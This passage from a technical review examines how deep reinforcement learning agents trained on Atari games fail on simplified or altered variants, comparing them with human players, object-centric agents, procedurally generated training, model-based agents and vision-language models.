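| Donkey Kong without barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |
| Freeway with black cars | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Frostbite with static ice | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Ms. Pac-Man in another maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
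| Space Invaders without shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |

PPO's score fell on every variant tested, while people's scores rose on all except one-armed Boxing. Most of the variants were no harder for PPO to learn from scratch, so the drops come mainly from what the agents had learned in the original games.

In Donkey Kong, by contrast, agents trained without barrels still scored 0, as did agents trained in Kangaroo without its dangers. Removing those dangers raised people's average score in Kangaroo from 2,344 to 12,200. A game can therefore be easy for people, who know to climb to the goal, but hard to learn by trial and error.

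The human scores are only a rough guide because so few people played each game. In Freeway, players made almost eight more crossings when the cars were black. Black cars are no easier to avoid, so the difference is more likely due to practice or chance than to the colour.

### Six algorithms and 17 games

Blüml and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale in 2025. They tested DQN, C51, PPO, IMPALA and two newer variants of DQN. Munchausen DQN changes the rewards to make training more stable, and i-DQN learns a chain of value functions, each supplying the targets for the next. The agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games, with sticky actions. The researchers trained the PPO agents themselves and took most of the others from public collections, which had no C51 agent for five of the 17 games.

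They then tested each agent on one to four variants of every game, without further learning and for 30 rounds per variant. The total number of variants is 30 in the main text but 32 in a figure caption and in the appendix's list.

To compare games with different scoring, they calculated a performance change:

change = [ (V − R_V) − (O − R_O) ] / |O − R_O|

Here O is the agent's score in the original game, V is its score in the variant, and R_O and R_V are the scores of random play in each. A result of 0% means the agent's lead over random play has not changed, and −100% means it has lost that lead completely.

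IMPALA scored 303 in the original Breakout and 76 when the paddle and ball were red. Random play scored 1.3 and 1.0, respectively.

- lead over random play in the original: 303 − 1.3 = 301.7
- lead over random play in the variant: 76 − 1.0 = 75.0
- change: (75.0 − 301.7) / 301.7 = −75%

The agent lost three quarters of its lead because of a new colour. It still scored 76 points, about two and a half times the professional tester's 30.5, so a large drop does not always mean poor play.

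### The human players

For the human comparison, Blüml and colleagues chose 15 games and one variant of each. They picked variants on which most agents had done worse and they expected people to do as well or better. This selection suits a search for failures, but it makes the 15 results an unrepresentative sample of how agents respond to changes.

They recruited English-speaking adults from around the world through the website Prolific. Each person played a single game and went through three stages:

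- 10 to 15 minutes of free practice on the original game
- 15 minutes of scored play on the original game
- 15 minutes of scored play on the variant

Participants received £7 and could earn up to £3 more for high scores. The researchers avoided professional gamers, who might do well at any game and so reveal little about how people adapt to a change.

The paper refers to 134 randomly selected users in one place and 128 in others. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study, and 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing, had technical problems or had not finished every stage. This leaves eight or nine people per game on average, so the human averages are uncertain. In Frostbite, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the variant runs from 1,369 to 15,306 points.

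### Results on the simplified games

The table shows ten of the 15 games. Each entry gives the score in the original game and then the score in the variant.

| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars stopped | 17.7 → 35.8 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Frostbite, still and aligned ice | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
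| Seaquest, no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Boxing, red player | −2.8 → −0.9 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 8.4 → 10.3 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Pong, opponent stops after each return | −15.2 → −12.2 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
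| Star Gunner, no mountains | 2,436 → 2,937 | 59,269 → 50,838 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, another maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

Blüml and colleagues report that human players improved drastically on 11 of the 15 games and notably on two more. The human players' scores fell slightly in Bank Heist and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. Most of the agents' scores fell, often to the level of random play.

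Freeway is the clearest case: people doubled their crossings when the cars were stopped, but DQN, C51 and i-DQN made none, and Munchausen DQN averaged fewer than one. These agents may have learned to wait for a car to pass, which a stationary car never does, but the study did not examine their moves. The cars' exact position also matters. In another stationary-car variant, labelled "edge", PPO made 39 crossings and Munchausen DQN made 40, while IMPALA fell from 33 to 11.

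Some of the worst results came from changing only the colours. In a recoloured River Raid, a game about flying a jet along a river, all five agents tested scored between 234 and 721, below the 1,476 scored by random play. But some colour changes did no harm. With red bricks in Breakout, DQN's score rose from 123 to 144 and PPO's from 391 to 413. The DQN agents of Beylier and colleagues, by contrast, lost nearly all their score when the bricks changed colour. The agents receive the game in greyscale, so the effect of a new colour may depend on how much it changes the brightness.

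Agents can also benefit from an easier game. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner stopped moving, IMPALA's score rose from about 167,000 to 878,000 and DQN's from 59,000 to 235,000, but PPO's fell from 29,000 to 4,000. People did not play this variant, which was not among the 15 they were given. The abstract's statement that agents "systematically" suffer huge drops on simpler games is therefore too strong, even though most of the results fit it.

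### How IMPALA could fail and stay above human level

IMPALA performed best of the six, yet it lost more than half of its lead over random play on 10 of the 15 games. Its average over all the variants still exceeded the professional tester's score because high scores in some games made up for low scores in others. It remained far ahead of the tester in the variants of Breakout, Space Invaders and Star Gunner, but scored 0 in those of Kangaroo, Seaquest, Frostbite and Bank Heist.

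One of the ten drops is doubtful. In Bowling, IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62 when only the top two pins were in play, but the formula gives a drop of 57% because the study lists random play at 63 points in the original game and 90 in the variant. The usual figure for random play in ordinary Bowling is 23, and a random player outscoring five of the six trained agents suggests an error.

Another weakness of the measure is that subtracting the random score does not correct for a change in the scale of scoring. In Asterix, changing the hero to Obelix raised the score of random play from 219 to 2,063, so the variant apparently awards many more points for the same play. People's scores rose about 15-fold and IMPALA's about 68-fold, but much of this increase must come from the scoring.

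Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA copes better because of how it collects data and updates its policy, but they did not test this. They also conclude that an agent's architecture matters more than its learning algorithm. Their evidence is hard to judge because the main text describes PPO's network as the same as DQN's, while the appendix describes it as similar to IMPALA's. If the appendix is right, the network alone cannot explain why IMPALA scored 76 points in the recoloured Breakout and PPO scored 4.

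### Agents that receive objects

People see a paddle and a ball rather than a grid of brightness values, so an agent that also represents the game as objects might adapt as people do. Blüml and colleagues tested several such object-centric agents, all trained with PPO. Some received images in which masks hid the background, and others received lists of objects and their properties. The tests also included SCoBots, the readable agents that had revealed the Pong shortcut.

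Colour changes had little effect on these agents, as expected, because an object's label and position stay the same. SCoBots based on decision trees lost less than 30% on nine of the 15 games, and their human-normalised score fell by 20% overall, the smallest drop of any agent in the study.

Changes to how a game plays were much harder for the object-centric agents, which all had large drops in performance on most of those variants. Blüml and colleagues concluded that object-centric input helps but is not enough. A list of objects gives an agent the positions of the ice blocks, but the agent still has to learn what to do when the blocks stop moving.

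The agents with masked images trained for 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual amount, so differences between them and the ordinary PPO agents trained on pixels may partly reflect shorter training.

### JAXtari: Atari games rewritten from scratch

HackAtari can change only what the console keeps in memory. It cannot move the ladders in Kangaroo, for example, because their fixed positions are not stored there. Blüml and colleagues also warned that agents may overfit to HackAtari's changes as it becomes popular. Other researchers have already begun to use it. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes tests on every combination of five paddle colours and five brick colours in Breakout.

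Much of the Darmstadt group later rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch in *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), using JAX, a software library for fast computation on graphics processors. Researchers can now edit the rules directly, for example to move the ladders, replace a coconut with a fireball or turn a bonus into a penalty. The new version is also much faster, so PPO can train on 100 million steps of pixel images in under an hour on one graphics processor.

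A rewritten game may differ from the original in small ways, so the researchers combined automatic and human checks. One language model wrote a specification of each game from manuals and documentation, and another compared the specification with the new code. People then examined the code and played both versions side by side. In Frostbite, pressing the fire button reverses the movement of the ice but removes one block from the igloo. The second model flagged that the new code removed no block once the igloo was complete, and a human player confirmed that the original game works the same way.

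Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO on 15 of the new games, with 10 million steps and three runs per game, then tested the agents on altered versions without further training. Performance fell on most of the alterations, including simplifications and new graphics that left the rules alone, and rarely improved. They also report that the average size of the change in score, ignoring its direction, was well above zero, and read this as a sign of consistent collapse. But large gains would raise that average too, so the evidence for a decline is the signed change.

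These experiments extend the earlier finding to a new implementation and a wider set of changes. Several of the same researchers ran both studies, so the check is not fully independent. The agents trained without sticky actions, which may have let them rely more on exact timing than the agents in the 2025 study could.

Delfosse and colleagues warn that not every modification is a meaningful test of generalisation. Some preserve the task, while others change its goal, difficulty or best strategy, and the researchers recommend reporting these kinds separately. One of their Frostbite modifications penalises the player for collecting fish, which normally earn a bonus. The fish's appearance does not reveal the new rule, and a fixed policy does not learn from the lost points. If it keeps collecting fish, it is doing what it was trained to do, and its low score is weak evidence of whether it understood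 the original game.

### Knowledge that people bring with them

The human players had practised for at most 15 minutes before their first scored game, but they had a lifetime of other experience. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) uses Frostbite to illustrate the difference. DQN played for about 924 hours, almost 500 times as long as the two hours a professional tester practised, and reached less than 10% of human-level performance. A later result was about 46% of human level after 231 hours, 19% after 116 hours and less than 3.5% after two hours. Random play gives about 1.5%. The tester cannot have learned everything needed in two hours, and had probably played some of the games before.

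*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) tried to find out which kinds of knowledge matter by redrawing a game to remove familiar cues. People did significantly worse when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. The expectation that such things will look alike ranked second in importance, after the knowledge that objects are worth exploring. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Human-level but not human-like*, also concluded that deep reinforcement learning agents do not use visual information the way people do.

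HackAtari mostly leaves such cues in place. In Kangaroo without monkeys, for example, people can still recognize the ladders and know what they are for. Part of the human advantage therefore comes from knowledge people had before playing, and the results do not show that people would learn better than an agent if both started with no knowledge.

Blüml and colleagues would accept much of this. They argue that people rely on models of the physical world, cause and effect, and guesses about what others want, and that researchers should build similar assumptions into agents. In their view, people's prior knowledge partly explains the gap. It does not make the agents' failures any smaller, since an agent that cannot cross an empty road has the same problem however people learned to cross one.

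### Whether the test was fair to the agents

Another objection is that the agents were trained only to score points in one game, and they became very good at it. Many of the PPO agents in the 2024 study also learned a variant well when they trained on it. The result is therefore more a criticism of training on a single game than proof of the limits of what the algorithms could learn.

Blüml and colleagues reply that testing on held-out data is normal in the rest of machine learning. They also point out that the *Nature* paper on DQN had itself set the aim of generalising to new situations, and it is reasonable to test agents against that aim. The reply does not fully justify comparing the agents with people, though, because the two groups took different tests:

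- People could keep learning. They had 15 minutes with each variant, which is enough for about six games of Freeway, and they could see whether a new tactic raised their score. The agents' networks could not change.
- People may have known what to expect. The information page that the researchers reproduce for Freeway states that all the cars have stopped. An agent had to respond to the picture alone.
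- People saw the game in colour. The agents received small greyscale images, in which a red ball that is obvious to a person may be a dim grey patch against black.

Some of people's improvement may also have come from practice, because everyone played the variant last, after at least 25 minutes of the original game, and no group played the original twice for comparison. This matters most where the gains were small, as in Breakout, Boxing and Pong, and less in Kangaroo, where scores rose fivefold. People did not get worse on the variants, which is enough to support the claim that they adapt easily.

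Human players did get worse in the Ms. Pac-Man variant. Their lead over random play fell by about 37%, compared with 67% to 98% for the agents. Blüml and colleagues suggest that players were tired, because most scores had already slipped a little between practice and the first scored stage. Players may also have learned a safe route that no longer worked in the new maze, they suggest, which would be much like the agents' problem. In the 2024 study, people's scores rose in a new maze, so the effect is uncertain. Blüml and colleagues still count all 15 variants as simplifications, but the new maze does not meet their own definition. The Bank Heist variant is also doubtful, because it replaces two banks with police cars that constantly chase the player. All five agents they tested scored 0 on it.

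Another concern is that memory edits may produce situations the original program never could. Witty and colleagues had argued that such unreachable states are the best test of generalisation, provided they are valid positions in the game. People played the edited games without trouble and usually scored more, so the edits did not make the games unplayable, although they may have produced pictures unlike any in the agents' training. Experiments in JAXtari, where researchers can change the rules directly, give similar results without memory edits.

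Percentage changes can make weak players look better than strong ones. In Breakout with a red paddle and ball, people improved by 32% and IMPALA lost 75%, but people averaged 10 points and IMPALA 76. In Space Invaders with shifted shields, DQN lost most of its score and still outscored the human players by 475 to 287. Performance change measures only how each player responds to a change in the game. Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot show which player is better, and they also report the normalised scores. Their title, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, sounds like a much wider claim, but they limit "intelligence" in a footnote to the ability to adapt to simplified versions of a task.

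## Attempts to make the policies more robust, 2018 to 2026

The agents that could not cross an empty road had trained on only one version of one game, and most attempts to fix this failure start by changing that. Dropout, L2 regularisation and random openings brought modest gains in 2018, and data augmentation prepared agents for some visual changes. Other researchers trained agents on thousands of levels, changed the amount of noise in training, hid everything on the screen except the objects, or let an agent keep learning after its game changed.

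### Thousands of levels

CoinRun is the platform game in which agents later ran past the coin when it was moved. Researchers at OpenAI built it for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how many levels an agent must train on before it can play new ones. A program generates each level from one of about four billion seed numbers. The levels vary in difficulty, length and number of obstacles.

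The researchers trained PPO agents for 256 million steps each on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. Another agent played a new level in every game, about two million in all. They tried both DQN's 2015 network design and the deeper one introduced with IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs.

| Training levels | DQN's network, training levels | DQN's network, new levels | IMPALA's network, training levels | IMPALA's network, new levels |
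|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| A new one every game | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, the DQN and IMPALA networks both solved almost all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones, even though the new levels had the same rules and kinds of obstacle in a different arrangement. With 4,000 training levels, IMPALA's network did nearly as well on new levels as on the ones it had trained on, while DQN's network still did 12 percentage points worse on new levels. Even with unlimited training levels, DQN's network solved only nine levels in ten.

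Both networks were trained with PPO, so the difference must come from their design. The CoinRun comparison therefore isolates the effect of architecture better than the comparison of six algorithms on simplified Atari games.

The number of training levels an agent needs to do well on new ones depends on the game. The researchers also built CoinRun-Platforms, in which coins are scattered over many platforms and the agent has to remember where it has been. Agents trained on 100 of its levels scored 14.0 in training and 2.2 on new levels. With about 25,600 training levels, both scores were 12.2. Agents trained on 16,000 randomly generated mazes solved 99% of those mazes and 87% of new ones. Solving 98% of new mazes took 64,000 training mazes.

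In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues extended the method to the 16 Procgen games. They trained PPO for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted to small sets in almost every game, and some games needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, the training score also rose once the set was large enough. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the mix of easy and hard levels, since an agent can learn a skill on an easy level and apply it to a hard one.

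DQN's network almost completely failed to learn when it faced this much variety. Wider versions of IMPALA's network learned faster and did better on new levels. Small networks are often good enough for a standard Atari game, which may be one reason researchers kept using them for so long.

Cobbe and colleagues also imitated Atari training in Procgen. Their agents always started on the same first level and moved to the next only after completing it, as in most Atari games. The agents became competent on the first several levels in most games but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers put the levels in random order, the agents' scores collapsed. Cobbe and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general. An Atari score can likewise rise through progress along one fixed series of screens.

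The standard Atari games lack the variety needed to train more robust policies. Their cartridges hold a few fixed layouts, and the 48 games with built-in variants average fewer than nine each. Rewritten games, such as those in JAXtari, can be varied more.

Even training on an unlimited number of levels makes an agent robust only to features that vary between those levels. In both CoinRun and Procgen, the test levels come from the same generator as the training levels. CoinRun's generator never moved the coin, so training on more of its levels could not teach agents to look for it elsewhere.

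### Learning from Atari's own variants

The console's mode and difficulty switches add a little variety, but a single setting often combines several changes. In *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) separated these changes for games including Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway. They described each variant as a combination of design factors, such as whether the shields move, and used analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, to attribute differences in scores to those factors.

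For two factors, the method treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + effect of A + effect of B + interaction of A and B + chance

The interaction is the difference between the effect of making both changes together and the sum of their separate effects. Suppose an agent scores 700 in basic Space Invaders, 500 with moving shields and 600 with a wider ship (invented numbers). If the effects added up, it would lose 300 points with both changes and score 400. If it scores 150 instead, the extra 250 points lost are the interaction. The analysis then calculates how much of the variation across all the variants each term accounts for.

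Rusu and colleagues found that the design factors and their interactions had a large effect on how well an agent could learn a variant. Agents trained on the basic game could sometimes play a variant without further learning, but interactions again explained much of the difference between good and bad results. Tests that change one factor at a time can therefore miss failures, because an agent may cope with faster cars and with buses separately but fail when it meets them together.

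Fine-tuning was more reliable. When a network trained on the basic game continued training on a variant, its earlier training helped in most cases, though Rusu and colleagues saw plenty of room for better methods. They also suggested that an agent might gain more by learning from several variants.

*Investigating Multi-task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests that idea with IMPALA. The agent trained on several variants of one game and then moved to variants of that game it had not seen. Using only one game reduced the risk that learning one task would worsen performance on another, a common problem when a single network learns very different games.

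Agents trained on more variants generalised better. All the agents received the same total amount of training data, so the benefit came from the variety. In some cases the advantage remained after 200 million frames of further training on the new variant. Training on more variants also required a larger network, in line with the results on CoinRun and Procgen.

These experiments are closer to the original problem than Procgen is because they use real Atari games, but they are limited by how few variants each game has. A game with eight settings might leave six for training and two for testing, and training on six kinds of traffic still doesn't expose an agent to stopped cars.

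### Noise in training

Sticky actions, random openings and random moves all add noise to training, and they usually seem to help. In CoinRun, the OpenAI researchers sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one during training. This improved performance on new levels more than dropout, L2 regularisation or data augmentation did. These results might suggest that an agent that will face noise should train with noise.

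Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, found that an agent trained in a noise-free game could score higher in a noisy version than an agent trained in that noisy version, even though only the first agent met a distribution shift. They compare the choice of training environment to practising tennis in a quiet indoor hall or on a windy court outside. They made the noisy games by adding measured amounts of noise to the original game's transition probabilities, p(s′ | s, a), to create a series at increasing distances from the original. They examined the effect in 60 variations of Atari games.

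A toy case shows how this can happen. An agent has two actions, one worth 1 point and the other worth 0, and it may try each of them once before it has to settle on one. Without noise, it always finds the better action. Now suppose that noise swaps the two actions 40% of the time. The better action then pays 1 point in 60% of trials and the worse one in 40%. After one trial of each, and a coin toss if they tie, an agent that trained with the noise picks the better action only 60% of the time. In the noisy game the two agents can expect

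- trained without noise: 0.60 points
- trained with noise: 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.52 points

The noise made it harder for the second agent to learn which action was better, though it would catch up with enough trials. The first agent's advantage also depends on the same action being best in both games. If noise makes a shortcut along a cliff edge too dangerous, an agent trained without noise will have learned the wrong route.

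This finding is compatible with the CoinRun result because the two tests differ. Bono and colleagues studied how to prepare an agent for noise, while the CoinRun researchers used noise to prepare agents for new layouts. Noise can widen an agent's experience by pushing it into unfamiliar positions, but it can also make the consequences of each action harder to learn. Which effect is larger probably depends on the game and how long the agent trains.

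Removing noise can also lower an agent's score. In their work on object masks, Blüml and colleagues trained PPO agents with sticky actions, then tested them with and without sticky actions. In the ordinary version of Frostbite, the agent that learned from the screen scored 296 with sticky actions and 47 without them. In Breakout, removing them raised the score from 148 to 290. The Breakout result is easy to understand because the game rewards exact timing. The researchers do not discuss the Frostbite result. One possibility is that without randomness, the agent made the same fatal mistake in every attempt, which a small delay would sometimes have prevented.

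### Hiding everything but the objects

Another approach removes the parts of the picture that an agent might wrongly rely on. Blüml and colleagues did this with object masks, which hide the background and had protected agents from the shortcut in Pong. They kept the network and the PPO algorithm the same, trained the agents on the ordinary versions of 12 games for 40 million frames, and tested them on variants without further learning.

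The table compares the ordinary greyscale screen with three kinds of mask. Each entry gives the score in the original game and then in the variant, both without sticky actions. The variants in the first four rows change only the game's appearance, and those in the last three change its layout or how its objects behave.

| Game and change | Greyscale screen | Objects as drawn | White boxes | A layer for each type |
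|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, red and blue boxers | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 | 99 → 99 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 | 380 → 374 |
| Freeway, black cars | 31.8 → 23.1 | 33.1 → 22.4 | 33.0 → 33.4 | 33.2 → 33.3 |
| River Raid, new colours | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 | 7,954 → 7,995 |
| Freeway, cars stopped at the edge | 31.8 → 7.3 | 33.1 → 0 | 33.0 → 0 | 33.2 → 7.8 |
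| Ms. Pac-Man, second maze | 3,174 → 168 | 5,880 → 435 | 4,833 → 426 | 7,188 → 264 |
| River Raid, straight river | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,939 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 | 7,954 → 2,932 |

Agents that saw white boxes or separate layers were hardly affected by new colours, and they played the original games no worse. Masks that keep each object's own colours helped less, and with black cars they did not help at all. One would expect this, because a white box looks the same whatever the object's colour.

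However, this approach still depends on software that can find the paddle before drawing a box around it. Blüml and colleagues used OCAtari, which was written to extract objects from these particular games. A general-purpose detector might miss a red paddle, causing the agent to fail. Labelling objects by type can also make an agent less robust. When the enemies in Amidar changed from warriors to pigs, the agent with a layer for each type fell from 526 points to 108, while the one with white boxes scored 531. Perhaps the pigs appeared in a layer that the first agent had not learned to avoid.

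Masks helped agents little when the game's behaviour changed. When the cars were stopped at the edge of the screen, leaving the road clear, the agents with white boxes still made no crossings.

In River Raid, the jet crashes if it touches the bank, but the masks hide the banks. The agents with masks still scored about 8,000, slightly more than the agent that could see the river. Blüml and colleagues explain that an agent can learn the river's course by playing, since the course is the same in every game. When they replaced the river with a straight channel, which should be easier to fly along, the agents with masks lost about two thirds of their score. The PPO agent that saw the whole screen lost 15%, while a DQN agent that also saw the whole screen improved from 8,987 to 13,066.

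This is some of the best evidence that Atari agents can play well from a memorised layout. The agent could not see the river banks, so it must have learned some other way to avoid them, and that stopped working when the river changed. The masks in Ms. Pac-Man also hide the walls of the maze, which a player would need to see in a new maze. The agent with separate layers scored more than twice as much as the agent with the full screen, then lost 96% of its score in the second maze.

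These scores come from the 2025 preprint by Blüml and colleagues. The journal version, *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2026), has a more cautious title, phrased as an open question.

### Agents with a learned model

In principle, a model-based agent has an advantage when the rules change. It predicts the next screen, so it can detect a change almost at once. If the cars in Freeway stop, its predictions of moving cars are wrong from the next frame onwards. A DQN agent gets a much weaker signal, because the values of two successive screens hardly differ and the clearest evidence, a lack of new points, may take many seconds to appear. Once the model-based agent's model is correct again, the agent can also use it to work out new moves without trying them all.

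*Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) describes an attempt to build such an agent. Its model learned from 500 CoinRun levels and then moved to harder levels outside that set. When the researchers compared the real screens with reconstructed ones, they found that their model included new enemies, while the models of the comparison methods left them out. An agent can hardly plan around an enemy that is missing from its model, though it can also model an enemy correctly and still run into it. The researchers also ran their method on different modes and difficulties of five Atari games.

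The earlier results do not establish whether a model makes an agent more robust. MuZero earned its high scores on the games it had trained on, Schema Networks were given labelled objects, and the Dreamer agents failed when their input was perturbed. A model can help an agent that interprets the image correctly and has time to update its predictions, but it does not protect an agent that misinterprets the image.

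### Vision-language models at the controls

People who played the simplified games already knew what a road, a ladder and a ball were. A vision-language model, a large neural network that takes in text and images and produces text, also starts a game with general knowledge. A researcher can give it the rules before the game starts, so in principle they could also tell it that the cars have stopped.

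*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of these models on 20 Atari games. Each request to a model contained the rules, the function of each button, the current frame and a few short clips of earlier play. The model replied with brief reasoning and one to ten actions, each lasting a tenth of a second. The game paused while the model generated its reply, so a slow reply carried no penalty. Each model played every game ten times, for 30 seconds of game time per run.

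Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks among the language models, and random play was consistently near the bottom. Specialised agents did far better. Fu and colleagues found publicly available agents, trained with a form of PPO, for 16 of the games, and these agents came first in 14 of them. They had trained at length on those games, while the language models started with only the instructions. The result shows that long practice on one game still gives a large advantage over much broader knowledge.

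To find out where the models went wrong, the researchers wrote 60 multiple-choice questions about frames from ten games and asked each question five times. The questions covered what is visible, which way something is moving, and what to do next. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models that played, and for GPT-5.6-Sol, a newer model the researchers used to judge the others' play.

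| Model and reasoning effort | Seeing | Motion | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 100 | 69 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 91 | 74 | 94 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 65 | 72 | 67 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, high | 88 | 93 | 98 |

Most of the models that played were better at detecting objects than at judging their motion. In one game of Breakout, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the ball as moving down and to the right when it was moving down and to the left, and moved the paddle the wrong way. More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5.4 answered 86% of all the questions correctly with low reasoning effort and 82% with high effort.

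GPT-5.6-Sol also examined 300 turns of play by three of the models and found an observable failure in 106. It attributed 41 of these to misjudged motion, 27 to poor decisions or control, and only one to a misunderstanding of the rules. These proportions are rough, because GPT-5.6-Sol makes mistakes as a judge and the sample included just one run per model and game, but they suggest that these models fail for quite different reasons from DQN. The language models mostly understood what the game required but could not track the ball, whereas DQN had excellent timing in the game it was trained on but no understanding that could carry over to another version.

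The models also tended to rely too heavily on the game's history. Fu and colleagues took 28 cases in which a model had misjudged where objects were and asked the same model again. It was wrong in 11 cases when the request included the full history and in three when it included only the current frame. In Breakout, Gemini 2.5 Flash did nothing in 49% of its turns in the second half of each run when it received the full history, compared with 0.7% when it received a short selection.

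Fu and colleagues used the standard games, so their study does not measure how these models respond to an altered one. Their scores might well drop less than those of policies trained on a single game, because the models have no learned behavior specific to each game, but a small drop from a low score would not be impressive. Newer models have also overtaken the ones tested. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 93% on the motion questions, against 74% for the best of the models that played, which shows that this particular weakness was shrinking quickly.

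### Learning after the change

The people who played the simplified games could keep learning, and letting an agent do the same seems an obvious remedy. Earlier fine-tuning experiments had allowed 50 million frames or more, which is over nine days of play at the console's speed.

In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) studied continued learning outside the emulator. They built a robot that moves a real Atari joystick with three small motors. The game runs on a small screen, a camera films it, and a computer chooses the moves. Markers next to the picture show the reward. The game keeps running while the agent chooses an action. The robot responds to an event on the screen after about 165 milliseconds, or ten frames of the game, plus the time the network needs to choose an action. The delay itself is not the problem, because the agent trains with it from the start.

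The agents learned six games (Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo) directly on the robot. Their algorithm resembles DQN, with a replay memory and a target network, but the network also receives a summary of the agent's recent actions. The summary helps when actions take effect late, because the right next action depends on those already taken. The agents made progress in every game in about five and a half hours of play per run.

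Javed and colleagues then tested policies that had learned for six hours, both on the robot they had trained on and on a second robot of the same design with a different joystick. The game, the rules and the picture were the same. The policies did worse on the second robot in all six games, especially in games that depend on timing. In Pong, the agent moved its paddle towards the ball but consistently missed it narrowly.

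This is a very small change in how the agent's actions are carried out, and it differs from the noise of sticky actions. Random delays vary from one move to the next, so an agent learns to correct for them as it goes. A second robot may be consistently slightly faster or slower, and a fixed policy will then make the same error every time. The Pong agent had learned the exact timing of one machine, although it clearly responded to the ball and had not memorised a sequence of moves.

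In two of the games, Javed and colleagues let the agent keep learning after the robot changed. Its performance dropped at first and then improved. The design of the replay memory probably affects this recovery. In the original DQN, one minute of play adds about 900 records to a memory of a million, so a minute after a change, only about one update in 35 would include any new experience. Javed and colleagues' agent reserves four of the 16 records in each update for its latest moves, so every update after the change includes experience with the new robot.

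The evidence for continued learning is still thin, since it comes from two games and a minor change to the equipment. The agents had trained for only six hours before the switch and might have kept improving on the first robot anyway, so some of the gain could come from extra practice rather than from adjusting to the second robot.
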